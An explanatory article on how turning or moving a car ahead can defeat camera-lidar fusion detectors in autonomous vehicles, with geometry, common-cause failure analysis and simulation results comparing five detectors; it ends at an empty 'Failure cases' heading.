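# How rotating or shifting objects can fool camera-lidar fusion in autonomous vehicles

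## Fusion detectors and semantic transformations

Autonomous vehicles have to locate the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around them. Many use both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A fusion detector is a model that takes a camera image and a lidar scan of the same moment and outputs labelled three-dimensional boxes around the objects in view. A single-sensor detector uses only the camera or only the lidar. Fusion has been common in the industry for years. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) named Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu's Apollo among the systems that used it.

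A fusion detector can put a box around a car that is a few metres ahead in the same lane, in plain view and facing straight along the road, then fail when the car turns a little, as it would at the start of a lane change. The detector either outputs no usable box or puts one where it no longer fits, even though nobody has tampered with the sensors or altered the car itself. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its study of simulated driving scenes with this failure. It also examines a similar failure in which the car keeps its heading but is a few metres further away.

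### Images, point clouds and boxes

A camera records light as a grid of coloured pixels. The image shows details that help identify an object, such as tail lights, number plates and the outline of a windscreen, but it doesn't record depth directly, so a small car nearby and a large one further away can cover the same pixels. Cameras also perform poorly in the dark.

A lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and detects those that bounce back. Each return becomes a point with three coordinates, and one sweep of the surroundings produces a point cloud that roughly shows the shape of the surfaces the pulses reached. The distances are accurate, but the point cloud captures little texture, so a poster looks much the same as the blank wall behind it.

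The detector uses the image and the point cloud to produce a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a confidence score. Seven numbers describe each box: three for the position of its centre, three for its width, height and length, and one for its heading, the direction in which the object points. The confidence score, between 0 and 1, is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object. Software later in the chain ignores boxes that score below a cut-off. Huang and colleagues use 0.8, which they describe as the usual value.

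Confidence says nothing about whether the box is in the right place. For that, researchers compare it with the true box by intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (volume that the two boxes share) / (volume that they cover together)

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for two boxes that do not overlap. A common pass mark is 0.5, but some benchmarks require 0.7.

These numbers allow sizeable position errors. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a predicted box of the right size and heading that sits too far forward by a distance d has an IoU of (4.5 − d)/(4.5 + d), which falls to 0.5 when d is 1.5 metres. A sideways error of 0.6 metres has the same effect. If only the heading is wrong, an error of 20 degrees still gives an IoU of about 0.66, and it takes an error of roughly 35 degrees to reach 0.5. A detector that missed a 20-degree turn but got everything else right would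 therefore still pass at 0.5. When the IoU of a slightly turned car falls below 0.5, the detector has usually got the position or size wrong as well.

### Three ways to combine the sensors

The argument for fusion is that each sensor makes up for what the other lacks. Cao and colleagues note that this assumes at least one of the sources can, in general, supply the correct result. Existing detectors differ a good deal in the stage at which they combine camera and lidar data.

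One option is to process each sensor's data mostly separately and combine the results late. *CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) starts with two ordinary detectors, one that proposes 2D boxes in the image and one that proposes 3D boxes in the point cloud. Detectors normally generate many overlapping candidates and then discard all but the best in each cluster, a step called non-maximum suppression. CLOCs takes the candidates before that step and rescores them with a small network trained to recognize agreement between the sensors. This agreement is partly geometric (a 3D box projected into the image should overlap a 2D box) and partly semantic (both boxes should contain the same kind of object). A low-scoring candidate from one sensor can therefore survive if it matches a candidate from the other. On KITTI, a widely used dataset of real driving scenes, Pang and colleagues reported large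 gains over earlier fusion methods, especially at long distance. At the time of submission, CLOCs ranked highest among the fusion methods on the official leaderboard.

Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel (2019) argued in *MVX-Net* that combining camera and lidar data this late prevents a network from learning how the two interact at early stages. Their detector combines them near the start. An image network first turns the picture into features, lists of numbers that summarise what is visible around each pixel. The detector then uses the camera's known position relative to the lidar to compute the pixel on which each lidar point would fall. It attaches the features at that pixel to the point and passes the points to a 3D network. The PointFusion variant does this point by point, while VoxelFusion does it for voxels, the small cells into which the 3D network divides space. MVX-Net ranked in the top two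 in five of six KITTI categories.

FocalsConv, presented by Chen, Li and colleagues in *Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (2022), belongs to the same family. Most of the space around a vehicle is empty, so 3D networks save computation by processing only the cells that contain points and those around them. FocalsConv also learns during training which of those cells matter most. The multi-sensor version adds image features and is trained end to end, so an error in the final boxes adjusts the camera and lidar parts together. It was among the top performers on nuScenes, another large driving dataset, but needed some extra computation because every nuScenes frame comes with six high-resolution images.

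Fusion need not involve learning. Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source systems that can drive a complete vehicle, both used hand-written fusion rules in the versions that Cao and colleagues examined in 2021. One network processes the image, another processes the point cloud, and fixed rules then match their results and determine which takes priority. Cao and colleagues see this choice as practical because engineers can swap one network for another, find faults more easily, and write safety rules into the code. They also think that deeper, learned fusion can reach higher accuracy, so the developers of these industrial systems may have given up some performance to make them easier to inspect.

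Designs such as MVX-Net are usually called early fusion, while CLOCs and the rule-based systems are called late fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), note that early fusion depends on precise calibration, while late fusion is open to attacks that deceive each sensor independently. They add that the logic that reconciles the sensors can also fail.

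### One parameter, two inputs

A semantic transformation is a physically meaningful change to a scene that can be described by a few parameters and does not change what the object is. For example, a car turned by 20 degrees is still recognizably a car. Here, rotation means turning an object about its vertical axis, and shifting means moving it along the road.

Huang and colleagues put this into symbols. Call the original image x and the original point cloud p, and let z be the parameter of the change, for instance the angle of rotation. Two functions describe what the change does to the data. T_x(x, z) is the image that the camera would have taken after the change, and T_p(p, z) is the point cloud that the lidar would have recorded. The detector then receives the altered pair in place of the original one:

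(x, p) → (T_x(x, z), T_p(p, z))

For rotation, positive values of z turn the car ahead clockwise and negative values turn it counterclockwise. For shifting, z is a distance in metres. In general, z can be a short list of numbers, such as one for heading and one for distance.

The same z enters both functions, so an adversary may not combine the image of a car at 20 degrees with the point cloud of a car at 5 degrees, because no arrangement of real objects would produce that pair. The definition therefore admits only physically realisable inputs, in which the image and point cloud agree. As a result, a safeguard that checks for disagreement between the raw camera and lidar data will not find any.

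The adversary may pick any z in a permitted range S, and knows enough to pick the worst. For a car ahead, write s for the confidence score of the detector's best box. What counts is then

min over z in S of s(T_x(x, z), T_p(p, z))

and likewise for the IoU. This minimum is the worst case. A detector passes the confidence test only if the score stays above the threshold at every angle or distance in the range, and one bad value is enough to fail it, however well the detector does everywhere else. Finding that value takes no knowledge of the detector's internals. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows those internals and black-box if not, and with a single parameter a black-box attacker can simply try a great many values and look at the results.

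The definition of an adversary does not require intent, although a person could deliberately park a car at a chosen angle. Huang and colleagues link rotation to cars that turn and shifting to cars that brake suddenly. They limit rotation to 30 degrees either way, partly because a car changing lanes usually turns by less than that. The adversary can therefore be read as the least favourable situation that ordinary traffic will eventually produce.

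A bad worst case is more alarming if someone can park a car at the failing angle and leave it there than if a car in traffic only passes through that angle. If a car takes three seconds to turn a right angle, it covers 30 degrees a second, and a lidar that sweeps ten times a second records it once every three degrees. A failure confined to one degree of heading might fall between two sweeps or spoil a single one, whereas a failure that spans 15 degrees would last for about half a second. The minimum alone does not distinguish these cases. A missed box also need not cause a crash. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, stress that an error at the sensors matters only if it survives fusion and the later modules, which track objects, predict their paths and plan the vehicle's own, and then changes how the vehicle moves.

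### Threats of other kinds

The same literature covers several other ways to mislead a detector, but results about them do not apply to a rotated car.

Pixel noise consists of changes to many pixels, too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to cause the network to make an error. The attacker can set each pixel separately, so even the small 64-by-87-pixel images that Huang and colleagues fed to their detectors have 5,568 pixels to adjust. A rotation is set by a single number, z, but it alters the input far more because whole regions of the image change when a car turns. A proof that a detector withstands small noise is therefore of little direct use against semantic transformations.

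Stickers and patches change how an object looks but not its shape. Cao and colleagues observe that they can fool a camera but barely affect a lidar point cloud, so they work poorly against fusion if the system gives the lidar data enough weight. Movement also makes them less effective, because the attacker designs the pattern in advance and the camera's view of it keeps changing with distance and angle.

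Specially shaped objects do affect both sensors. Cao and colleagues used optimisation to deform the surfaces of everyday objects, such as a traffic cone, until the networks processing camera and lidar data both missed them. As with a rotation, one physical cause alters both inputs. However, the attacker searches over thousands of possible dents and bulges to create a new object, whereas a semantic transformation uses an existing object without changing its shape.

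Laser spoofing interferes with the lidar measurement itself. A lidar locates surfaces by the pulses that return to it, so an attacker by the roadside can deceive it by sending well-timed pulses. Injection attacks plant points where there is no object, while removal attacks suppress the points of a real object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list several practical obstacles, including the laser's limited angle and range, the small number of points it can plant, and timing checks and signal encoding in newer lidars.

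Researchers have recently begun to study whether a camera helps against such attacks. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated injection and removal on 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long, and ran nine detectors on the results. Only one, LoGoNet, combines camera and lidar. An injection succeeded if the detector put a box on the phantom car with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a removal succeeded if no box matched the real car at that level. The table compares LoGoNet with two lidar-only detectors from the same test: CenterPoint, which uses one sweep at a time, and PTT, which uses 32.

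| Detector | Sensors | Sweeps used | Injection succeeds | Removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | lidar | 1 | 10–32% | 77–100% |
| LoGoNet | camera and lidar | 1 | 11–37% | 68–100% |
| PTT | lidar | 32 | 14–50% | 50–99% |

The ranges cover six settings of each attack, from few planted points to many and from narrow to wide removal sectors. The camera seems to have helped LoGoNet little. LoGoNet detected phantom objects about as often as CenterPoint did, and against removal attacks a longer memory helped more than a second sensor. But one fusion detector is weak evidence for a general claim, and these models differ in more than their sensors. The success rates for removal may also include cars that a detector would have missed without an attack. Zhang, Panse and colleagues did not use spoofing hardware and leave tests with it to future work.

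Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, directly targeted the agreement between sensors. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar point cloud, at the same place in the scene, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. The detector reported the phantom with a confidence above 0.5 in 342 of 400 KITTI scenes (85.5 per cent), with rates of 88 per cent for cars and 83 per cent for pedestrians. They made these changes only in the data, assuming that an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer could produce the same inputs, and did not show that they can. Khan and Hasan describe the detector as an early-fusion pipeline around PointPillars, but standard PointPillars uses only lidar, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of planted points than about fusion.

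The attacker in their scenario needs two devices, an estimate of the victim's calibration, and timing precise enough to place both false signals in the same fusion cycle while the victim vehicle is moving. With a car at an unusual angle, the camera and lidar data agree without any such effort, because the light and the laser pulses bounce off the same metal. Every measurement is also genuine, so the defences now appearing in lidar hardware, which check for counterfeit pulses, do not apply.

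### How much of the research concerns fusion

Most published attacks target a single sensor. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025, and their main table lists 17 under cameras, 17 under lidar, 7 under radar and 7 under fusion. Of the seven fusion studies, two involve satellite positioning and five involve object detection. Elsewhere they count six fusion-level attacks, so the number depends on the criterion, but the share is around one in seven or eight. They also found that many single-sensor papers recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether it would work.

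The survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues is broader, covering 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on drones and ground robots as well as cars. It sorts the attacks into 34 types, only one of which hides an object from camera and lidar together. The survey bases that type on three papers.

Rotation and shifting fit badly into either scheme. Khan and colleagues divide the means of attack into patches, adversarial objects and signal spoofers, and an unmodified car at an awkward angle is none of these. The nearest entry in the other survey covers vehicles that drive so as to mislead the module that predicts other road users' movements, but that error arises in the forecast, after the detector has found the car.

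## Why one change in the scene can mislead both sensors

The case for fusion as a safeguard depends on one of the sensors always being right. Cao and colleagues point out that some fusion rule can then recover the truth, whatever has gone wrong with the other sensor. The argument is valid, but it shows only that a suitable rule exists. Engineers have to choose the rule, or train a network that does the same job, before anyone knows which sensor will be wrong, and a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two sensors.

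### The independence argument

A second sensor helps less if it tends to fail when the first does. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, considers two sensing systems that each fail with probability p. If their failures are independent, both fail at once with probability p². Weast sets p to 2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly the chance that a human driver has an injury accident in an hour of driving. Both systems would then fail together with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 50,000 times less often than either fails alone.

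Weast, writing from Intel, describes a design with two systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the vehicle by itself. Weast argues that feeding all the sensors into a single channel provides redundancy but not independence, because that channel relies on every sensor working. A fusion detector is such a channel.

Fusion still helps when only one sensor receives bad data. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) compared early and late fusion with single-sensor detectors. On clean data, the fusion models scored 0.361 and 0.350 for accuracy, against 0.322 for images alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. They also held up better when an attack altered only one input. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), simple black-box lidar spoofing generally succeeded less than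 5 per cent of the time against three widely used fusion algorithms. A fourth, EPNet, remained vulnerable, possibly because it produces so many false detections anyway. Nearly 40 per cent of its detections on unaltered KITTI data were false. In both studies, the other sensor's data stayed clean by design.

### A shared cause

According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), fusion algorithms often assume that sensors degrade independently and that their measurements agree. Direct sunlight fits the first assumption, since it can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. Calibration and timing errors violate the second assumption. When a car in the scene turns, the measurements still agree, but the turn changes what both sensors record at the same moment, so there is no reason to expect their errors to be independent.

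Safety engineers call such a factor a common cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a slippery road, which impairs both steering and braking, so a vehicle may fail to slow down in time despite its fail-safe. Engineers can often isolate hardware and software faults from one another. Performance limits are harder to separate. These are cases where every component works as designed and the result is still poor, such as when a detector misses a turned car. Using sensors that work on different physical principles reduces the influence of common causes on these limits but does not remove it.

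An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 1 per cent of scenes are hard. In a hard scene, the camera network and the lidar network each miss the car half the time, and in any other scene each misses it one time in a thousand. Suppose also that their misses are independent within any one scene. Each network then misses about 0.6 per cent of cars overall. The p² calculation gives 0.0036 per cent as the share of cars that both miss, but the true figure is 0.25 per cent, about 70 times higher. Nearly all of those joint misses occur in hard scenes.

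In general, if c(z) and l(z) are the two networks' chances of missing the car when the scene has parameter z, then

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses) + Cov(c(z), l(z))

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the headings or distances that are hard for one network tend to be hard for the other. Rather than accept the average, an adversary who chooses z can pick a hard scene, where in this example both networks miss the car a quarter of the time.

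### What turning and shifting do to the data

Take a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, directly ahead and facing away. When it turns by an angle θ, its visible width is approximately

1.8 cos θ + 4.5 sin θ

The first term is the rear of the car and the second is its flank, which was hidden before the turn.

| Heading θ | Visible width | Share of the width that is flank |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.80 m | 0% |
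| 10° | 2.55 m | 31% |
| 20° | 3.23 m | 48% |
| 30° | 3.81 m | 59% |

A turn of 10 degrees makes the car look 42 per cent wider. Beyond about 22 degrees, the side takes up more of the view than the rear. In the image, doors and wheels appear beside the tail lights. In the point cloud, the patch of points from the nearly flat rear becomes an L shape. The lidar pulses that reach the side hit it at a shallow angle.

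Shifting the car changes the amount of data the sensors collect more than the shape of that data. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so when the car moves from 10 metres away to 15, its width and height in the image both fall to two thirds, and its area falls to four ninths. A lidar sends out pulses at fixed angles, so the number that hit the car also falls to about four ninths. A car that produced 100 returns at 10 metres would produce about 44 at 15.

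These are approximations. The width formula leaves out perspective, which makes the nearer parts of a turned car look larger, and treats the body as a rectangular block, without rounded corners or a roof visible to a high-mounted sensor. The lidar estimate leaves out returns too weak to register, pulses that pass through glass, and the gaps between scan lines, which make the count fall in steps. The distances are also measured to the car's visible surface. If 10 and 15 metres were the distances to its centre, its rear would be at 7.75 and 12.75 metres, and its image width would fall to 61 per cent instead of 67.

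Geometry therefore guarantees that both inputs change, and by a lot. It does not guarantee that either network will fail.

### Why the errors need not coincide

The two sensors have different weaknesses, which is the best reply to the common-cause argument. A network that works from images has to infer depth from cues such as size. For a car of real width W at distance Z, the width in the image is w = fW/Z, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Rearranged, this gives

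Z = fW/w

Any error in the assumed width, W, produces an equal percentage error in distance. If a network mistook the 2.55-metre-wide outline of a car turned by 10 degrees for the rear of a 1.8-metre-wide car facing straight ahead, it would place a car 10 metres away at about 7 metres. Real detectors have other cues, including the car's height, which a turn hardly changes, and the point where the tyres meet the road. But the depth error from misjudging the outline by one pixel grows with the square of the distance, so it is 2.25 times as large at 15 metres as at 10.

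Lidar does not have this problem, because it times each pulse. A car farther away produces fewer returns, but each one still measures distance directly.

Each sensor can therefore have a bad worst case without the combination having one. For example, the camera data might mislead a network only at headings between 20 and 25 degrees, and the lidar data only between −15 and −10 degrees. An ideal fusion rule would then never fail, because at every heading at least one sensor would be right. It could fail only if the two ranges overlapped.

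Simulation results suggest that the sensors fail differently. When Huang and colleagues searched distances from 10 to 15 metres, the worst-case IoU of the lidar-only detector SECOND stayed above 0.5 in 81 per cent of scenes, but its confidence stayed above 0.8 in none. For the camera-only MonoCon, the figures were 2 per cent for IoU and 27 per cent for confidence. Huang and colleagues think lidar's accurate ranging and the lack of depth information in images could explain why SECOND did better at the longer distances, but they did not isolate this in a test.

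Direct measurement also has limits. When a car faces straight ahead, the lidar returns come mostly from its rear, and the centre of the correct box is 2.25 metres beyond that surface, so the network has to infer the car's length. If it places the rear perfectly but makes the box 3.5 metres long instead of 4.5, the IoU drops to 0.78. Turning the car can help by exposing its side, and with it the length, but the same turn can still produce a point pattern that the network handles badly.

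### From a position error to a failed box

For a box that is off by e metres along the length of the car but otherwise correct, solving the earlier IoU formula for e gives the largest error that a given pass mark allows:

e = 4.5 × (1 − IoU)/(1 + IoU)

Raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the permitted error from 1.5 metres to 0.79. For a car 15 metres away, those errors are 10 and about 5 per cent of the distance. A camera network whose estimate of the car's size was off by a tenth, with nothing else to correct it, would be at the limit of the easier test and fail the harder one.

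Small errors can also combine to make a detection fail. A box that sits 1 metre too far forward has an IoU of 0.64, and one that sits 0.3 metres to the side has an IoU of 0.71. Both pass the 0.5 threshold, but a box with both errors has an IoU of 0.48 and fails.

A detector can fail in this way without its confidence score dropping. Huang and colleagues measured an extreme case in simulation, using headings up to 15 degrees either way. FocalsConv's confidence stayed above 0.8 in all 62 scenes, but in every scene its IoU fell below 0.5 for at least one heading.

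*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) treats a misplaced object as a separate type of error from a missed object or a phantom one. In its example, a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stopped car 150 metres ahead. A position error of 5 metres, less than 3.5 per cent of the distance, can determine whether the stopped car appears to be at the roadside or in the vehicle's own lane, which would require immediate hard braking. Both sensors can contribute to a detection that identifies the object correctly but misplaces it. The p² calculation does not cover such cases well because it counts each system as either working or failing.

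### How an error passes through each kind of fusion

In a late-fusion design such as CLOCs, the critical failure occurs when the lidar detector proposes no 3D box near the turned car. The camera's detection can raise the score of a weak box, but it needs a box to support. Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why CLOCs proved more robust than SECOND, the lidar detector inside it. They suggest that the camera side may propose candidates that the lidar side misses.

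But rescoring does not move a box, and checking for agreement in the image catches some errors much better than others. Suppose a car has turned 20 degrees and a lidar candidate has the right position but the old heading. The candidate's outline in the image is 1.80 metres wide and the car's is 3.23, so they overlap by at most 0.56 and the mismatch is easy to detect. Now suppose the car is 15 metres away and the candidate has the right heading but is 1.5 metres too far back. Its outline is only 9 per cent smaller in width and height and still overlaps the camera's box by about 0.8, although the 3D IoU is only 0.5. These figures come from geometry alone and nobody has measured them in CLOCs, but they show how a camera could confirm a box that is in the wrong place.

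Early fusion allows a different kind of error. In MVX-Net, a lidar point on the side of a turned car may have accurate coordinates, but if the image network handles that view badly, the image features attached to the point could resemble those of a wall. The 3D network then receives these misleading features along with the coordinates. MVX-Net has no separate lidar result to fall back on because it has already merged the two kinds of data.

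Experiments with optimised patterns confirm that errors can spread this way. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) altered only the camera images. A patch on the road caused one fusion model, BEVFusion-PKU, to miss nearby objects, while another, DeepInteraction, was unaffected. They conclude that a fusion model's weakest point depends on its most vulnerable sensor, which is nearly the opposite of the premise that the better sensor will compensate for the weaker one. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) placed an optimised object on car roofs and rendered it consistently into both inputs. They traced the successful attacks mainly to corrupted image features and found that the detector was more vulnerable with the camera than with lidar alone. They also found that projecting image features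 into 3D could create false detections far away.

These results come from optimised patterns, so they show that an error can follow this path, but not that turning an ordinary car to an awkward angle would cause one. Huang and colleagues suspect something similar in FocalsConv, which might perform poorly on shifted objects because it depends heavily on image features. If so, the fused detector could fail at a distance where the lidar data would have been good enough.

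With hand-written rules, the outcome depends on which sensor has priority. A rule that gives lidar priority will accept a misplaced lidar box. A rule that requires both sensors to agree would miss 0.95 per cent of cars in the invented example above, because it loses a car whenever either sensor misses it. Accepting a detection from either sensor would reduce that to 0.25 per cent, since both would have to miss the car. But this looser rule also accepts every false detection from either network, and Weast notes that false detections can make a vehicle brake or swerve unnecessarily.

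If neither network detects the car, no rule can restore it. Cao and colleagues used this fact to attack rule-based systems. They lowered both networks' confidence at once, so they did not need to model the rules.

### Rare headings and distances in training data

The geometry explains why both inputs change. The usual explanation for why a network copes with one heading and fails at another is that its training covered some headings better than others. Training reduces a detector's average error over a set of recorded or simulated scenes, so each heading counts in proportion to how often it appears. If cars at 20 to 25 degrees make up 1 per cent of the examples, a detector that fails on all of them loses only about one percentage point of average accuracy. A worst-case evaluation gives those headings the same weight as any others, however rare they are in the examples.

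Ordinary driving produces few such examples directly ahead. A car changing lanes that moves 3.5 metres sideways over 50 metres of road is angled on average only 4 degrees from the direction of the road. Larger angles occur when cars turn at junctions or pull out of parking spaces, but they last only briefly.

A gap of this kind would affect both sensors, because developers usually train the camera and lidar parts of a fusion detector on the same recordings. A heading that is rare in the images is therefore equally rare in the point clouds. This would be a common cause of errors in addition to the geometry. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) offers some indirect evidence. Its experiments included networks given views of 3D handwritten digits from different directions, and it concludes that one cannot simply assume errors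 are independent, even when networks use different sources of data. The paper also cautions that its results do not apply directly to sensors as physically different as cameras and lidars.

Huang and colleagues trained five detectors on 3,500 simulated frames and tested them on 1,500 more from the same town. All five scored 100 per cent on the test frames, but well below that when the search covered every heading or distance in a range. The average over ordinary traffic had hidden these failures. The results fit the coverage explanation, that similar examples were rare in training, but do not rule out other causes.

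However, side views of cars are not rare in driving data. A car in the next lane, 10 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, shows its side at about 19 degrees even when it is driving straight. The same view is unusual directly ahead, where it means that the car has turned. A network might recognize the car easily but get its heading or position wrong, which would produce a confident but misplaced box.

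Rarity is an even less convincing explanation for shifting. A two-second gap at 50 kilometres per hour is 28 metres, so a car 15 metres ahead is not unusual on a real road. Yet Huang and colleagues found that their detectors were accurate below 10 metres and much worse by 15. Loss of detail seems a likelier cause, since their images were so small and the car's share of each image falls by more than half between 10 and 15 metres. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by adding the missing headings and distances to the training set in one run and raising the image resolution in another, then repeating the search after each change.

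## Simulation: searching every heading and distance

In a simulator, a loop over one number can turn the car ahead through 60 degrees in steps of a hundredth of a degree while the rest of the scene stays still, which nobody can do on a real road. Huang and colleagues ran their search in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that renders the camera image and works out where each lidar pulse would land. The image and point cloud therefore agree at every heading and distance.

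The researchers placed their own vehicle at 15 randomly chosen points in one of CARLA's towns and put another car in front of it. They varied the car's colour (blue, red or black) and ran scenes with and without buildings and pedestrians. They ran 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for shifting, without covering every combination at every point. In the rotation scenes, the car turned by up to 30 degrees either way. In the shifting scenes, it faced straight ahead at a distance of 10 to 15 metres.

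### Why a grid can replace a gradient attack

A standard attack on a neural network with known internals is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes how the output would change with each adjustable number in the input, moves all of those numbers a small step in the harmful direction, pulls them back if they have left the permitted range, and repeats. This works well when there are thousands of adjustable numbers and too many combinations to try them all. But PGD follows only the local slope, so it can stop at a moderately bad input and miss a much worse one.

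A rotation has one adjustable number, the heading. Huang and colleagues tried about 6,000 headings, spaced 0.01 degrees apart, and about 5,000 distances, spaced 1 millimetre apart. For each scene they kept the worst confidence and the worst IoU. They describe this as equivalent to PGD with the same step size, but it is if anything stronger, because PGD would visit only some of the grid points that the search covers. The search also needs no formula for how the image depends on the heading, and the simulator does not supply one.

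A detector could fail at a heading between two grid points, so the results are an upper limit on worst-case performance. But the gaps are tiny, since turning a 4.5-metre car by 0.01 degrees moves its bumpers by about 0.4 millimetres, far less than a 64-by-87-pixel image can resolve.

Adding a second parameter greatly increases the computation required, and a grid over heading and distance together would need 30 million detector runs for every scene. Huang and colleagues searched the two separately, so their results do not cover a car that is both turned and farther away.

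### Rotation

The table gives the percentage of the 62 scenes in which each detector passed at every heading in the range. A detector passed the confidence test if its score stayed above 0.8, and the IoU test if the overlap with the true box stayed above 0.5. The detectors are the ordinary versions, without the smoothing that Huang and colleagues add for their proofs. All five passed in all 62 scenes when nobody searched for a bad heading.

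| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, ±10° | Confidence, ±20° | Confidence, ±30° | IoU, ±10° | IoU, ±20° | IoU, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 58.1 | 58.1 | 32.3 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 19.4 | 19.4 | 1.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 51.6 |
| CLOCs | both | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 80.6 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | both | 100 | 90.3 | 3.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 75.8 |

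At ±30 degrees, CLOCs placed its box correctly in 50 of the 62 scenes, but its confidence stayed high in only two. FocalsConv's confidence stayed high in 61 scenes, but it misplaced the box in all of them.

The first problem is easier to fix, because engineers can lower the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 0.8, MVX-Net passes the confidence test at ±30 degrees in all 62 scenes, and CLOCs passes in 46. A lower cut-off would also produce more false detections, which neither test measures. No cut-off would help FocalsConv, because its scores stay high while its boxes are wrong.

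Those boxes were still roughly in the right area. If the pass mark for IoU is lowered to 0.3, FocalsConv passes in 60 scenes at ±30 degrees. An IoU between 0.3 and 0.5 means the box is off by 1.5 to 2.4 metres, if the whole error lies along the length of the car. The published figures don't include the direction of the error, which matters because a vehicle may brake too late for a car it places too far away.

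Since each range contains the narrower ones, the results also show roughly where failures begin. CLOCs stayed confident in all 62 scenes up to ±20 degrees but in only 13 up to ±25, so in the other 49 its confidence first fell below 0.8 between 20 and 25 degrees, on one side or the other. The same happened to MVX-Net in 54 scenes. FocalsConv's boxes first failed between 10 and 15 degrees in 60 scenes. Failures started at similar headings with three colours of car in 15 places, which a distracting object in one scene would not explain. The likely cause is something the detector learned, or failed to learn, in training.

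### Shifting

The second table gives the same percentages for the car at different distances.

| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, 10–12 m | Confidence, 10–13 m | Confidence, 10–15 m | IoU, 10–12 m | IoU, 10–13 m | IoU, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 62.9 | 56.5 | 27.4 | 74.2 | 72.6 | 1.6 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| CLOCs | both | 100 | 85.5 | 64.5 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
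| FocalsConv | both | 96.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | both | 88.7 | 88.7 | 21.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

FocalsConv passed the confidence test in 60 scenes up to 12 metres, but in none up to 13. MonoCon, which uses only a camera, still passed in 35 scenes up to 13 metres. FocalsConv's boxes failed at a shorter distance, between 10 and 11 metres, in every scene.

CLOCs and SECOND have identical IoU results from 10–12 metres onwards. CLOCs can only rescore SECOND's boxes, so this would be expected if SECOND had no good candidate in the 12 failed scenes. The paper does not list the scenes, so the match could be a coincidence. Under rotation, CLOCs kept a good box at ±30 degrees in 50 scenes, while SECOND did so in 32. In the extra scenes, SECOND had presumably proposed a good box but scored a worse one higher.

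Huang and colleagues chose the range of 10 to 15 metres because the detectors' performance fell there. In their 2024 preprint, they gave another reason, that the detectors began to differ at around 11 metres. Either way, they already knew the detectors had trouble in this range when they chose it, so these percentages are not estimates of how often a detector fails in traffic.

### Whether fusion is more robust

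Huang and colleagues conclude, partly from results for smoothed versions of the detectors, that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones and that the design of the fusion matters. Some of the unsmoothed results favor single-sensor models instead. At ±30 degrees, the camera-only MonoCon stayed confident in 20 scenes, while the fusion models CLOCs and MVX-Net each did so in two. The lidar-only SECOND placed its boxes far better than FocalsConv, another fusion model, at every range wider than ±10 degrees.

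A vehicle needs a box that is both confident and in the right place, so it makes sense to require a detector to pass both tests in the same scene. The paper reports the tests separately, but the number of scenes in which a detector passes both can't exceed the number in which it passes the harder one. The table gives this upper limit, out of 62 scenes.

| Detector | ±20° | ±30° | 10–13 m | 10–15 m |
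|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 33 | 0 | 35 | 1 |
| SECOND | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 55 | 2 | 50 | 40 |
| FocalsConv | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 56 | 2 | 55 | 13 |

On this measure, CLOCs and MVX-Net beat both single-sensor detectors by a wide margin, except at ±30 degrees, where all five detectors fail almost everywhere. Their lead does not depend on using upper limits. At 10–13 metres, for example, CLOCs must have passed both tests in at least 41 scenes, which is more than the most MonoCon could have passed. FocalsConv also uses both sensors but does worse than the camera-only detector.

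Whether fusion is more robust therefore depends on the detector, the transformation and the metric. In this study, the choice of fusion network made more difference than having a second sensor.

### Failure cases

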